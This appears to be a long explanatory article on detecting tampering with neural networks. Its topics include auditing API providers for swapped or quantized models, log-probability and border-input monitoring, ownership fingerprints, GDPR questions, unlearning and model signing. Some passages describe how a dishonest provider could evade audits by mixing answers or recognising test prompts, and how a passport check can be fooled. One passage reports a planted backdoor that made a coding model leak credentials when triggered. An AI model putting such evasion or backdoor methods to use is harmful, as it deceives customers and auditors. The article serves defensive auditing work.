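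To judge whether 3 is large, the checker can compare it with the values of *D* from the other ways to split the four answers into pairs. There are only two, and they give *D* = 0 and *D* = −3. The real split has the highest value, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to show a difference. With ten answers on each side there are 92,378 splits, and the checker can raise an alarm if the real one is among the top 5%, which sets the false alarm rate at 5%. Gao, Liang and Guestrin mostly used a slightly more powerful variant that draws extra answers from the reference copy.

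They tested five open models against quantized versions and versions that watermark their text. The median detection rate was 77.4%, and the test was weakest at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after one pass through the data, even when those examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia. When an entirely different model had replaced the original, the test always detected the change in their trials, except between members of the Llama family, where the detection rate fell to about 75%.

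### Audits of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one of four Llama models from Meta offered by one of nine companies. The audit accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights, so a test rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. Each test had a false alarm rate of at most 1%, and an endpoint failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it. Eleven endpoints failed. A single test cost less than a dollar even at the most expensive endpoint.

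Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia fragments, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Its answers were less varied than the reference answers, but a different sampling setting could also explain that, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

A pass is hard to interpret too. Together.ai passed every test although it had disclosed that it used quantization. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, and the paper states that no provider saw the work before publication.)

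Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. They trained text classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Standard benchmarks also barely distinguished the versions. On a large multiple-choice test, Llama-3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version 77.84%, a gap that an auditor with a limited budget could easily miss. Asking the model for its name helps only against crude substitutions, because a quantized model gives the same name as the original and a system prompt can make a model give a false one.

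Model Equality Testing also did worse in their tests. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantization less than 20% of the time. They judged significance by reshuffling the answers, which can reduce the detection rate, but it's unclear whether that explains the whole gap.

On larger models, the test worked until the provider mixed honest and substituted answers. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. Mixing works because *D* estimates a squared difference. If a share *q* of the answers comes from the substitute, the expected value of *D* is *q*² times its value under full substitution, or 4% for *q* = 0.2. Random variation in *D* shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the auditor would need about 25 times as many to compensate, or 6,250 instead of 250.

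A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Wikipedia fragments are harder to recognise than a published exam, but an auditor who sends the same 25 fragments repeatedly creates a pattern that the provider could detect.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines a newer concern, "shadow" services that resell access to commercial models. It combines Model Equality Testing with a classifier that identifies which known model is answering. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from official ones on both a mathematics and a science exam, and the classifier's results were consistent with this. The tests covered eight model configurations and four sets of questions, with a false alarm rate of 5%. If all 32 combinations were tested, one or two false alarms would be expected by chance, so agreement between the two methods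 is stronger evidence than a single rejection. The paper also cautions that a pass does not prove the model is genuine, because the test covers only the questions asked.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies 16 models from ten families and tries to estimate what share of queries a reseller diverts to another model. It counts an alarm as false only if the service runs the claimed model in the reference configuration. An honest service with different settings could therefore set off alarms that the paper doesn't count in its false alarm rate.

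### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually as logarithms. These log probabilities reveal small changes to the model that would rarely alter the text. Chauvin and colleagues send the single-letter prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates.

The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because a server processes several users' requests together and the mix affects rounding. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over repeated requests. With *a*<sub>i</sub> as the earlier average for token *i* and *b*<sub>i</sub> as the later one, the size of the change over *n* tokens is

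*S* = (|*a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*a*<sub>n</sub> − *b*<sub>n</sub>|) / *n*.

If one average moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and another from −1.20 to −1.10, *S* is 0.065. Reshuffling the replies between the two sets shows whether chance could produce a value that large.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise. Many of the alterations were very small. The last column below gives the probability that a method scores an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one; random guessing would give 50%. The costs are for collecting one reply per prompt every hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

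| Method | What it compares | Tokens per test, in / out | Cost per year | Changed model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 210,000 / 9,900 | $332 | 87.8% |
| Model Equality Testing | Continuations of 25 prompts | 29,000 / 20,000 | $146 | 67.0% |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 28 / 20 | $0.14 | 91.5% |

Log probability tracking could reliably detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the removal of about one weight in 1,000. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a compact correction to the weights, was harder to detect, both for this method and for the others. At the learning rate in these tests, 256 steps of LoRA moved one model's weights only about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

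Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. A 5% false alarm rate would have produced about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they flagged a change only if *S* exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This stricter threshold makes chance alarms unlikely, but the live monitor would miss many changes that the laboratory test could detect.

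The monitor flagged 37 changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were in models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes it was asked about. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests an update to the software that converts numbers into text.

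Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A host could also recognise a prompt that is just "x" and answer it from an unmodified copy of the model. The checker could make this harder by varying the prompt, since longer prompts worked about as well.

### Prompts on the border between two tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of inputs near a decision boundary so that probabilities are not needed. The method searches for prompts, called border inputs, at which two tokens almost tie for first place.

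Suppose the first token's raw score exceeds the second's by *d*. The model then picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>).

At an exact tie, this probability is 50% at any temperature above zero. If a change to the weights raises *d* to 0.01, the probability rises to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. When a prompt has one clear top token, raising *d* from 1 to 1.01 at the lower temperature doesn't change the model's output. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the evidence from a tied prompt grows without limit for almost any small change to the weights, while the evidence from a prompt with one clear top token vanishes.

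Exact ties should almost never occur among real numbers, but computers round, and fluctuations between requests obscure small gaps, so the search is simple. The checker sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts. Later checks use three new answers per prompt.

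Three answers to a single prompt are too few to detect a change reliably. With two equally likely tokens, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. If the prompts are independent, all five do this only about once in 1,000 checks, but an hourly check would still produce this result eight or nine times a year. For live services, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore checked once a day and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. This makes false alarms by chance very unlikely but misses short-lived changes.

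In tests on nine open models, the method scored a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing did so 61% of the time at the same cost and 88% of the time at $67 a year. Border inputs were found at 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method failed at two endpoints that hid the model's preliminary reasoning, because the checker couldn't see the first token.

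An earlier run followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of them occurred because the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. This is better evidence than an unexplained shift, though customers could have learned of the change from the changelog without running the test.

The same paper describes ESF, a 2025 method that selects sensitive prompts by analysing activity in the model's second-to-last layer. ESF is closer to the methods for image classifiers because it needs the model's weights to find its prompts, whereas finding border inputs takes only queries.

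### Why fragile marks are rare

All these methods leave the model unchanged. Fragile watermarks embedded in language models seem to be rare. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says that integrity checks for these models largely borrow from work on earlier neural networks. Another survey, *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024), calls for a fragile scheme for language models. One may have appeared since, but most published watermarks for these models serve to prove ownership.

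The owners' commercial worries explain much of this. In January 2024, an anonymous user published a model that the French company Mistral had shared early with a business partner, and Mistral traced the leak to one of the partner's employees. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and another in which developers released a modified version of an open model without crediting its makers. An owner in either position needs a mark that survives modification, and the survey lists robustness among the five main properties of such marks.

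Fragile marks are also poorly suited to language models because users of public weights routinely quantize them, fine-tune them and merge them with other models, which would break the mark. An owner could still hide a digest in the low-order bits of a language model's weights, but a signed digest stored separately works better, as it does for image classifiers. A customer who can only send queries cannot embed a mark, but can already detect small changes using token probabilities or border inputs.

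A watermark in a model's text differs from a mark in the model itself. A host can, for example, make a secret set of tokens slightly more likely at each step, and a detector can later count how often they appear. This helps trace where the text came from, but it doesn't show which weights produced it, because a host can apply the same watermark to the output of several models. Some methods train the text watermark into the weights, but Xu and colleagues still class them as text watermarks because their purpose is to trace text.

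### Marks that prove descent

*FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) embeds an ownership fingerprint of ten short prompts paired with unlikely answers, such as "MODEL OWNER" with "MICROSOFT". Earlier schemes often used gibberish triggers, which a host can filter out more easily than ordinary words because the model assigns them a very low probability.

The method edits a few layers in which a matrix of weights *W* turns a list of numbers *k*, produced by the prompt, into another list *v* that steers the answer. It looks for a change Δ that minimises

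‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *v*‖² + ‖Δ*K*‖²,

where *K* collects the lists produced by ordinary text and by fingerprints already embedded. The first term makes the trigger produce the chosen answer, and the second keeps everything else the same. A further step restricts Δ to directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

For example, a single output might have weights 2 and 1. Ordinary text produces the list (1, 0) and an output of 2, while the trigger produces (1, 1) and an output of 3. The owner can make the trigger produce 10 by raising the second weight to 8, which leaves the output for ordinary text at 2. The example also suggests why the mark lasts through fine-tuning on ordinary text. The second weight is multiplied by zero on such text, so its gradient is zero.

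Wang and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on up to 52,000 examples, three times over, using both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, and 94% to 100% of the fingerprints survived. A surviving fingerprint is therefore strong evidence that a model descends from the marked one, but it doesn't show that the model is unaltered. Someone could fine-tune a marked model to give dangerous advice, and the owner would probably still get the right answers to all ten prompts.

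In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) also use an error-correcting code, which expands their signature, the word "Verified", into 192 bits. Each bit corresponds to an ordinary question with two acceptable answers, and a secret key determines which answer means 1. The unmarked model already gives the required answer to about half the questions, so they edit only its answers to the rest.

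The 192 answers form 24 groups of eight. If *e* groups contain a wrong answer and *r* are unreadable, the owner can recover the signature as long as

2*e* + *r* ≤ 16.

Eight groups, a third of the total, could therefore be wrong in every answer without affecting the result. An unmarked model fails because it gets about half of the answers wrong, spread over nearly every group. To prevent false claims, the owner commits to the signature and key before releasing the model, as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues.

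On three open models, the signature survived every change that Hong and colleagues tried, including pruning 20% of the weights, quantization to four bits, and merging in which the marked model contributed only a fifth of the mixture. Passing such a mixture is useful in an ownership dispute, but a customer who had paid for the original model would want the check to fail.

A third scheme also identifies the source of a leaked copy. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, mark models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, known as experts. A secret trigger makes the model send tokens to experts in a pattern that encodes the customer's identity. The owner trains a set of small add-ons once and merges a different combination into each copy. The owner could identify the right customer up to 100% of the time from the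 weights and at least 98.8% of the time from token probabilities. DeepAuth's signatures for image classifiers also show whose copy is running, but they break when someone alters the copy, whereas this pattern is designed to survive attempts at removal.

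## Privacy law and embedded patterns

A check for tampering can involve personal data. An owner may make trigger inputs from photographs of real people, keep a register of which customer has which copy, or run a filter that examines every user's input. The weights may also contain personal data if the owner trained the model on people's photographs or messages. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs all of these uses in the European Union.

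The regulation dates from 2016, a year before Uchida and colleagues published their watermark, and it mentions neither watermarks nor trapdoors. How it applies to them therefore has to be inferred from its general rules.

### Duties for and against checking

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation needs a stated purpose for using such data. It may not collect more than the purpose requires or keep the data longer than necessary, and it must keep the data accurate and secure. Under Article 17, people can have their data erased in certain cases, such as when its use depended on their consent and they withdraw it.

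Some of these duties support the use of tamper checks. Article 5 includes "integrity and confidentiality" as a principle. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, including the continuing integrity of the systems that process the data and regular tests of the security measures. A hospital whose model reads patients' scans could reasonably treat a tamper check as part of that duty. The EU's AI Act adds separate security duties for high-risk systems. Articles 5 and 32 don't prescribe a method, and Article 32 lets an organisation take cost into account. Where a signed digest would be enough to detect tampering, it is easier to justify than a mark trained into the model, because it contains no personal data and doesn't change the model's predictions.

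If an intruder who altered the model also gained access to personal data, the organisation generally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator. A single tampering alarm doesn't establish a breach, since most alarms are false when tampering is rare, so the organisation needs a second check it can do quickly, such as comparing the model with a clean copy.

That deadline may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and on 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Digital Rulebook* (2026) that the Council would allow 96 hours and require notification only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. None of these changes was in force on 24 November, because negotiations were still waiting for the European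 Parliament to adopt its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### When weights count as personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The opinion states that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge each model by how easily someone could extract personal data from it, either through a deliberate attack or accidentally through ordinary queries. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* lists membership inference and model inversion as attacks that this assessment should cover.

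Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts bankruptcy risk. An attacker who learns that someone's record was used to train it may learn something about that person's financial history. Model inversion uses the model to construct a typical input for a given label, which can reveal a face if each label is a person.

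If the weights contain personal data, an owner who sends them to an outside auditor for a white-box check is disclosing that data and needs a legal basis to do so. Sending a 256-bit digest of the weights avoids this, because nobody can reconstruct millions of weights from it.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation that follow a ruling of the EU Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. By the same reasoning, a model could be anonymous for a customer who can only send queries but not for the owner, who has the weights and the training records.

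Passing a tamper check doesn't make a model lawful if its owner trained it on personal data unlawfully. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, regulators can respond with fines, temporary limits on processing or orders to erase the data. Later use of the model should be unaffected if the owner can show that the model has since become anonymous.

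### Triggers made from people's photographs

Some ownership watermarks use altered training images as triggers. Boenisch describes schemes that add a company name, a logo or noise to training images and teach the model a wrong label for them. For a face recogniser, those images would show real people.

The model has to learn these pictures well enough to return the chosen label reliably. Anyone who submits one and gets that label back has good evidence that the picture was in the training data, which is what a membership inference attack tries to find out. If the label is another person's name, the owner has deliberately attached false information to someone, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to keep personal data accurate.

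Synthetic triggers avoid both problems. Adi and colleagues used abstract images, and Zhu and colleagues generated random-looking ones from a key. A dishonest host can easily recognise such images, so an owner who wants natural-looking triggers could photograph objects instead. For the traffic-sign classifier, the owner could photograph signs with no people or number plates in view.

Sensitive inputs raise a smaller privacy problem, because the owner doesn't train the model on them. But several search methods start from an ordinary photograph and limit how much they change it. If the photograph shows a face, the face stays recognisable and the owner sends it to the host at every check. Gao, Tang and colleagues avoid this by starting from random pixels for their matched pairs.

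### Deleting a person's data

When someone asks for erasure, the owner can delete that person's records from the training set, but the trained model may still reveal information about the person. Graves and colleagues argue that deleting the records is therefore not enough. Whether the law requires a change to the weights depends on whether the model still contains the person's data, which is assessed case by case under the EDPB's test.

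The obvious remedy is to train a new model without the records, but this takes a lot of computation. Graves and colleagues first tried a less demanding version, continuing to train the old model on the remaining data. This took too long to be practical, and even extensive further training did not stop the leaks. They propose two other methods. One gives the sensitive examples random wrong labels and briefly retrains the network on them. The other, amnesiac unlearning, subtracts the changes that the examples made to the network during training.

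Training changes the weights a little after each batch of examples. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and three batches change it by +0.10, −0.04 and +0.03, so that it ends at 0.59. If the person's photograph was in the second batch, the owner undoes that batch's change and gets 0.63. Training without the photograph would have produced a different weight, because the third change depended on the second. When the owner undoes only a few batches, the difference is small and the model stays accurate.

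The owner has to save the changes from every batch that might later need undoing. For ResNet18, the changes from one batch take as much space as the model itself, so 1,000 batches need about 44 gigabytes. Undoing a batch also removes what the network learned from the other examples in it. Adi and colleagues put two trigger images into each batch, so undoing a batch would remove a little of the watermark too.

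Amnesiac unlearning would therefore disturb a fragile mark even if the owner had never planned to touch it. All these methods change the weights, so a digest would no longer match, and sensitive inputs might change their labels. The owner should handle the deletion as an authorised update:

1. Remove the person's data and test the new model with membership inference.
2. Embed a new mark or search for new sensitive inputs, then record the new answers and digest.
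3. Replace every deployed copy.
4. Delete the old copies, including the reference copy used for checks.

Owners can easily forget to delete the old clean copy of a model. They keep it to compare with a model that may have been altered, but after a person's data is erased from the deployed model, the copy may be the last place where that data remains. The old digest can stay in the records because it reveals nothing about the person.

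NeuroPots automatically restores its honey weights from a protected copy whenever their sums change. If the owner changed those weights to delete data but did not update the copy, the defence would treat the change as an attack and restore the old values.

Organisations normally have a month to respond to an erasure request, so a model owner could handle several requests in one update, as long as this causes no undue delay.

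### Hiding a person behind a backdoor

A backdoor can also serve as a privacy measure. In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) work with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the two. An attacker can show CLIP photographs of a person with a list of candidate names. If CLIP picks the correct name, it has probably learned to connect the person's face with their name, which suggests that the person was in the training data.

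To break the connection, Hintersdorf and colleagues use the person's name as a trigger that produces the embedding of a neutral phrase, such as "a person". They fine-tune a copy of the text network by minimising

−average of *d*(*M*(*x*), *M*′(*x*)) − α × average of *d*(Δ, *M*′(*z*)) + β‖θ′ − θ‖.

*M* is the original network and *M*′ the copy, *x* is ordinary text, *z* is text containing the name, and Δ is the neutral embedding. *d* is cosine similarity. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary text close to their original values, the second moves the embeddings of text containing the name toward Δ, and the third keeps the new weights θ′ close to the old weights θ. Fine-tuning takes a few minutes. Faces are harder to remove than names because a face's appearance changes with angle and lighting.

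This stops the network from connecting the face with the name, but it may not erase the information stored in the network. A recent Belgian case raises a similar question about paper records. After leaving the Catholic Church, a man wanted the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptism register, but the diocese only struck through his entry, leaving it legible. Advocate General Laila Medina said in a non-binding opinion of 1 October 2026, described by Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, that he may seek erasure, and that the Church must obscure the identifying details if the national court finds no overriding reason to keep them. Although the case doesn't concern neural networks, an owner who only suppresses an answer should expect to be asked whether someone with the weights could recover it.

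A model's owner can also use a backdoor to test whether a deletion worked. The owner plants a trigger in the records to be removed, applies the deletion method to a test model, and tries the trigger again. If the trigger still works, the method has not removed all of the records' influence on the model.

### Auditing a deletion with a hidden passport

A customer who asks for a deletion usually cannot tell whether it has happened. *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden mark to let an authority check. The method builds on LoRA, which corrects a model's weights by adding the product of two small matrices, *B* and *A*. It inserts a third matrix *C*, called a passport, between them, making the correction *BCA*.

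Before deployment, the provider decides which groups of data someone might want to delete and gives each group a random, fixed passport. The provider then trains *A* and *B* so that the network ignores a group when that group's passport is in place and works normally on everything else. To carry out a deletion, the provider switches passports, with no further training.

The provider hides the passport *C* by splitting it into two factors and multiplying one into *B* and the other into *A*. The customer receives what looks like an ordinary LoRA correction, but an authority that holds the original *A* and *B* can recover the passport from it.

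Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with *B* = 2, *A* = 3 and *C* = 4. Splitting 4 into 2 × 2 gives the published values *B*′ = 4 and *A*′ = 6. The authority computes 4 × 6 / (2 × 3) = 4, which matches the passport. If someone raised *A*′ to 6.6, the result would be 4.4 and the check would fail. For real matrices, the authority uses pseudoinverses instead of division. Rounding causes relative errors of about one in a million, and Hendrix and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.01.

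However, the formula misses some changes to *B*′. Suppose *B* has two entries, (2, 0), so the correction affects only the first of two outputs, and *B*′ is (4, 0). If someone changes *B*′ to (4, 5), the correction now affects the second output too. But the pseudoinverse of *B* is (0.5, 0), so the second entry of *B*′ is multiplied by zero and the authority still recovers a passport of 4. A tamperer needs only *B*′ to work out which changes will go unnoticed. The authority therefore needs the second check that Hendrix and colleagues recommend, which compares the model's behaviour with that of a reference copy. This check can also miss a backdoor, because it tests only a limited set of inputs.

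In the main tests, the network had to forget one class of photographs. The membership column gives the success rate of a membership inference attack on the forgotten photographs, so a lower rate is better.

| Photographs | Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the rest | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 98.63% | 97.11% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained without the class | 0% | 96.50% | 14.0% |
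| CIFAR-10 | TrustErase | 0% | 96.82% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 87.59% | 90.44% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained without the class | 0% | 85.86% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TrustErase | 0% | 88.35% | 26.0% |

TrustErase's results were close to those of full retraining on both sets. Training for ten single-class deletions took about an hour on one graphics card, while the other methods averaged 19 minutes per deletion. A second network can combine passports, for example to forget two classes at once. It achieved complete forgetting for 96 of 100 combinations that it had not seen in training.

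The method suits erasure requests less well than these results suggest. People ask to have their own records deleted, rather than a whole class such as pictures of dogs, and TrustErase cannot give each record its own passport. The owner has to fix the groups before training, and Hendrix and colleagues tested at most 100 of them. The authority and the providers also keep *A*, *B* and all the passports, including one that erases nothing. They could restore the deleted knowledge at any time, so the model might be anonymous for a customer but not for them. Hendrix and colleagues assume that the authority is honest and leave to future work a cryptographic proof that would remove this assumption.

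### Marks that identify a customer

When each customer's copy has its own mark, as with DeepAuth, the register of who holds which copy will contain personal data if the customers are individuals. The results of each check may also contain personal data. For example, they could show that a particular person's car was online at a certain time.

Boenisch describes a scheme in which an outside certification authority endorses a serial number for each copy. This helps in an ownership dispute but gives a second organisation information about the copies. An owner can limit the privacy risk by using random serial numbers, storing the register separately from the check results, and deleting entries once they are no longer needed. For business customers, one mark per company is usually enough and avoids naming employees.

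A host that sees only a random serial number may have no realistic way to identify the customer. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the number could then be personal data for the owner but not for the host. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council wants to write this approach into a new Article 25a while keeping the present definition of personal data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, however, reports a warning from the campaign group noyb that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Either way, the owner who keeps the register can still identify the customers and remains bound by the GDPR.

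### Filters that examine every input

The trapdoor detector of Shan and colleagues examines the network's internal activity for every user's input. If a service receives a million photographs a day and the detector has a 5% false alarm rate, it will flag about 50,000 legitimate ones. An owner who keeps flagged photographs for staff to review would quickly collect many of other people's pictures.

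Security can be a legitimate reason for such processing, and the GDPR's preamble mentions network security as an example. The owner still has to tell users about the filter and may not reuse the photographs for an unrelated purpose, such as training the next model. The filter can compute the similarity score in memory, store only the score and the decision, and discard the photograph. If an investigation requires the flagged inputs, the owner can keep them for a few days and limit who sees them.

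Face recognition needs more care, because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. A false alarm could also lock someone out of a bank account. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 doesn't cover sensitive data, automated decisions, impact assessments or data protection by design, although A&O Shearman notes that the EDPB flagged them as important. An owner therefore can't rely on that opinion to settle how such a filter should work.

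A proposed Article 88bis could make a filter easier to justify. According to noyb, it would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data. People would keep a right to object in specific cases.

Most other tamper checks avoid this privacy issue. RADAR and NeuroPots examine the model's weights, and an owner who tests the model with synthetic inputs doesn't need to see other people's inputs.

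### Differential privacy and memorised triggers

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let *D* be a training set and *D*′ the same set without one example. A training method satisfies the definition if, for every set *S* of possible models,

P(trained on *D*, the model is in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> P(trained on *D*′, the model is in *S*),

and if the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. (Practical methods also add a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side.)

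Differential privacy conflicts with trigger inputs, which work only if the model memorises a few unusual examples. Suppose an owner trains a ten-label classifier on 100 unrelated abstract images, each with a random label. A model trained without a given image would match that image's label 10% of the time, and differential privacy limits the probability to 0.1 × e<sup>ε</sup> when the image is included. At ε = 1 that is 27%, so on average no more than 27 of the 100 triggers can work. At ε = 2 the limit is 74. At ε = 3 the bound exceeds 100% and no longer restricts anything, but applying the definition to wrong answers still requires at least four or five failures on average.

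The conflict arises in the usual training method, which caps how much each example can change the network and then adds random noise. A trigger with an arbitrary label would cause a large change because the network assigns a high probability to another answer. If the cap is 1 and the change would be of size 10, capping removes nine-tenths of it, and the noise may obscure the rest.

Planted trapdoors conflict much less with differential privacy because many examples share one pattern. For *k* examples, the limit grows to e<sup>*k*ε</sup>. Shan and colleagues needed at least 3 trapdoored examples for every 100 clean ones, or 300 for a clean set of 10,000. With 300 examples, even a very strict ε of 0.01 gives a limit of e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, which is too loose to stop the network from learning the pattern.

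An owner can have both privacy and triggers by first training on the personal data with differential privacy, then embedding synthetic triggers without using that data again. Later steps can't weaken the guarantee unless they use the personal data. The fragile mark of Zhu and colleagues would need a small change, because its first stage reuses a tenth of the training photographs. Public photographs could replace them, though accuracy would drop somewhat if they differ much from the originals. Sensitive inputs require no training, so differential privacy doesn't limit them.

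Differential privacy doesn't replace erasure. Graves and colleagues point out that it limits what can leak about each record but gives the owner no way to make a trained model forget one.

### Checking a model with encrypted queries

Homomorphic encryption lets a host compute on numbers it cannot read. The user encrypts a photograph, the host runs the network on the encrypted values, and only the user can decrypt the answer. In 2020, Xu and others proposed a way to combine this with integrity checks.

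Encrypting queries would protect privacy and also prevent the host from examining inputs, which Hoque and colleagues found is enough to recognise most sensitive ones. The host could still look for patterns in when queries arrive or which account sends them. The owner would also need to record the expected answers under the same encrypted computation, because such computation often replaces parts of the network with approximations that could change the label of a sensitive input.

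Running the network on encrypted inputs takes heavy computation and prevents the host from filtering those inputs. A trapdoor detector, for example, can't read encrypted activity. The host could compute the similarity score under encryption, but only the sender could decrypt it, and the sender may be the attacker.

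## Use in practice, standards and alternatives

Several distributors of neural networks now sign their files, as software publishers sign programs, but the practice is not yet widespread. Some cloud companies also offer hardware that reports which program it is running. The published evidence for fragile watermarks, sensitive inputs and trapdoors comes almost entirely from research groups.

### Embedded checks outside the laboratory

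Researchers tested sensitive inputs for image classifiers, fragile watermarks and trapdoors in laboratories, on networks they had trained or downloaded, and their papers document no use in a product. The search for border inputs at 131 commercial endpoints comes closer to a field trial because it involved live language-model services, but it was run by outside researchers rather than a customer or a model's owner.

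MPAI describes an intended use of fragile watermarks in which a specialist provider inserts the mark for the owner, but the description includes no company that has adopted it.

Companies may also use such checks privately. An owner who tests a host with secret inputs has good reason not to announce it, because the host might start looking for those inputs.

### Signed model files

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models, which *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains. The model publisher's software computes a digest of every file in the model and lists the digests in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key and stores the result in a separate file.

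For the traffic-sign classifier, the manifest might cover the weights, a configuration file and the list of label names. If an intruder swapped "stop" and "speed limit" in that list, the weights and any mark hidden in them would stay the same, but the list's digest would no longer match the one in the manifest.

Companies already use this kind of check. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs one command to compare them. Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, creates a signature when someone uploads a model and verifies it on its own servers, as Mihai Maruseac explains in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). The team behind IBM's Granite models uses the same family of tools.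 Maruseac says that model hubs and machine-learning software in general have yet to adopt signing.

OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a signing service that lets publishers prove their identity through an existing account, so they have no long-term private key to lose or leak. The format also accepts ordinary keys and certificates because many organisations haven't adopted Sigstore.

A signature protects a model only up to the last time someone verified it. Maruseac says that some users will verify a model after downloading it and then keep it in storage they trust. In July 2026 he said that PyTorch and other machine-learning software might in future verify a model automatically each time they load it. Until that happens, an operator who wants to detect later changes to the file has to repeat the check.

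A signature also stops matching when a customer makes a permitted change to the model, such as quantizing it. Version 2 of the format should let a publisher attach several signed statements to a model, for example that model B is a quantized copy of model A. In the current version each statement needs its own file, so a model with a long history could come with dozens of files. Maruseac's group considered putting each statement on its own line in a single document, but someone could then delete a line, such as one that recorded a poor test result.

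A valid signature also doesn't make a model safe. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that users first decide whose signed claims they trust. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics card to plant a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When a coding tool ran the model and the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials. An attacker could publish such a copy with a valid signature under his own name, and verification would fail only if he claimed to be Alibaba.

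In another of Maruseac's examples, interns sabotaged other interns' training by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training later resumed. If the company signed only the finished model, the signature would cover the damaged weights. The company would detect the change if it signed each checkpoint and verified the signature before resuming training.

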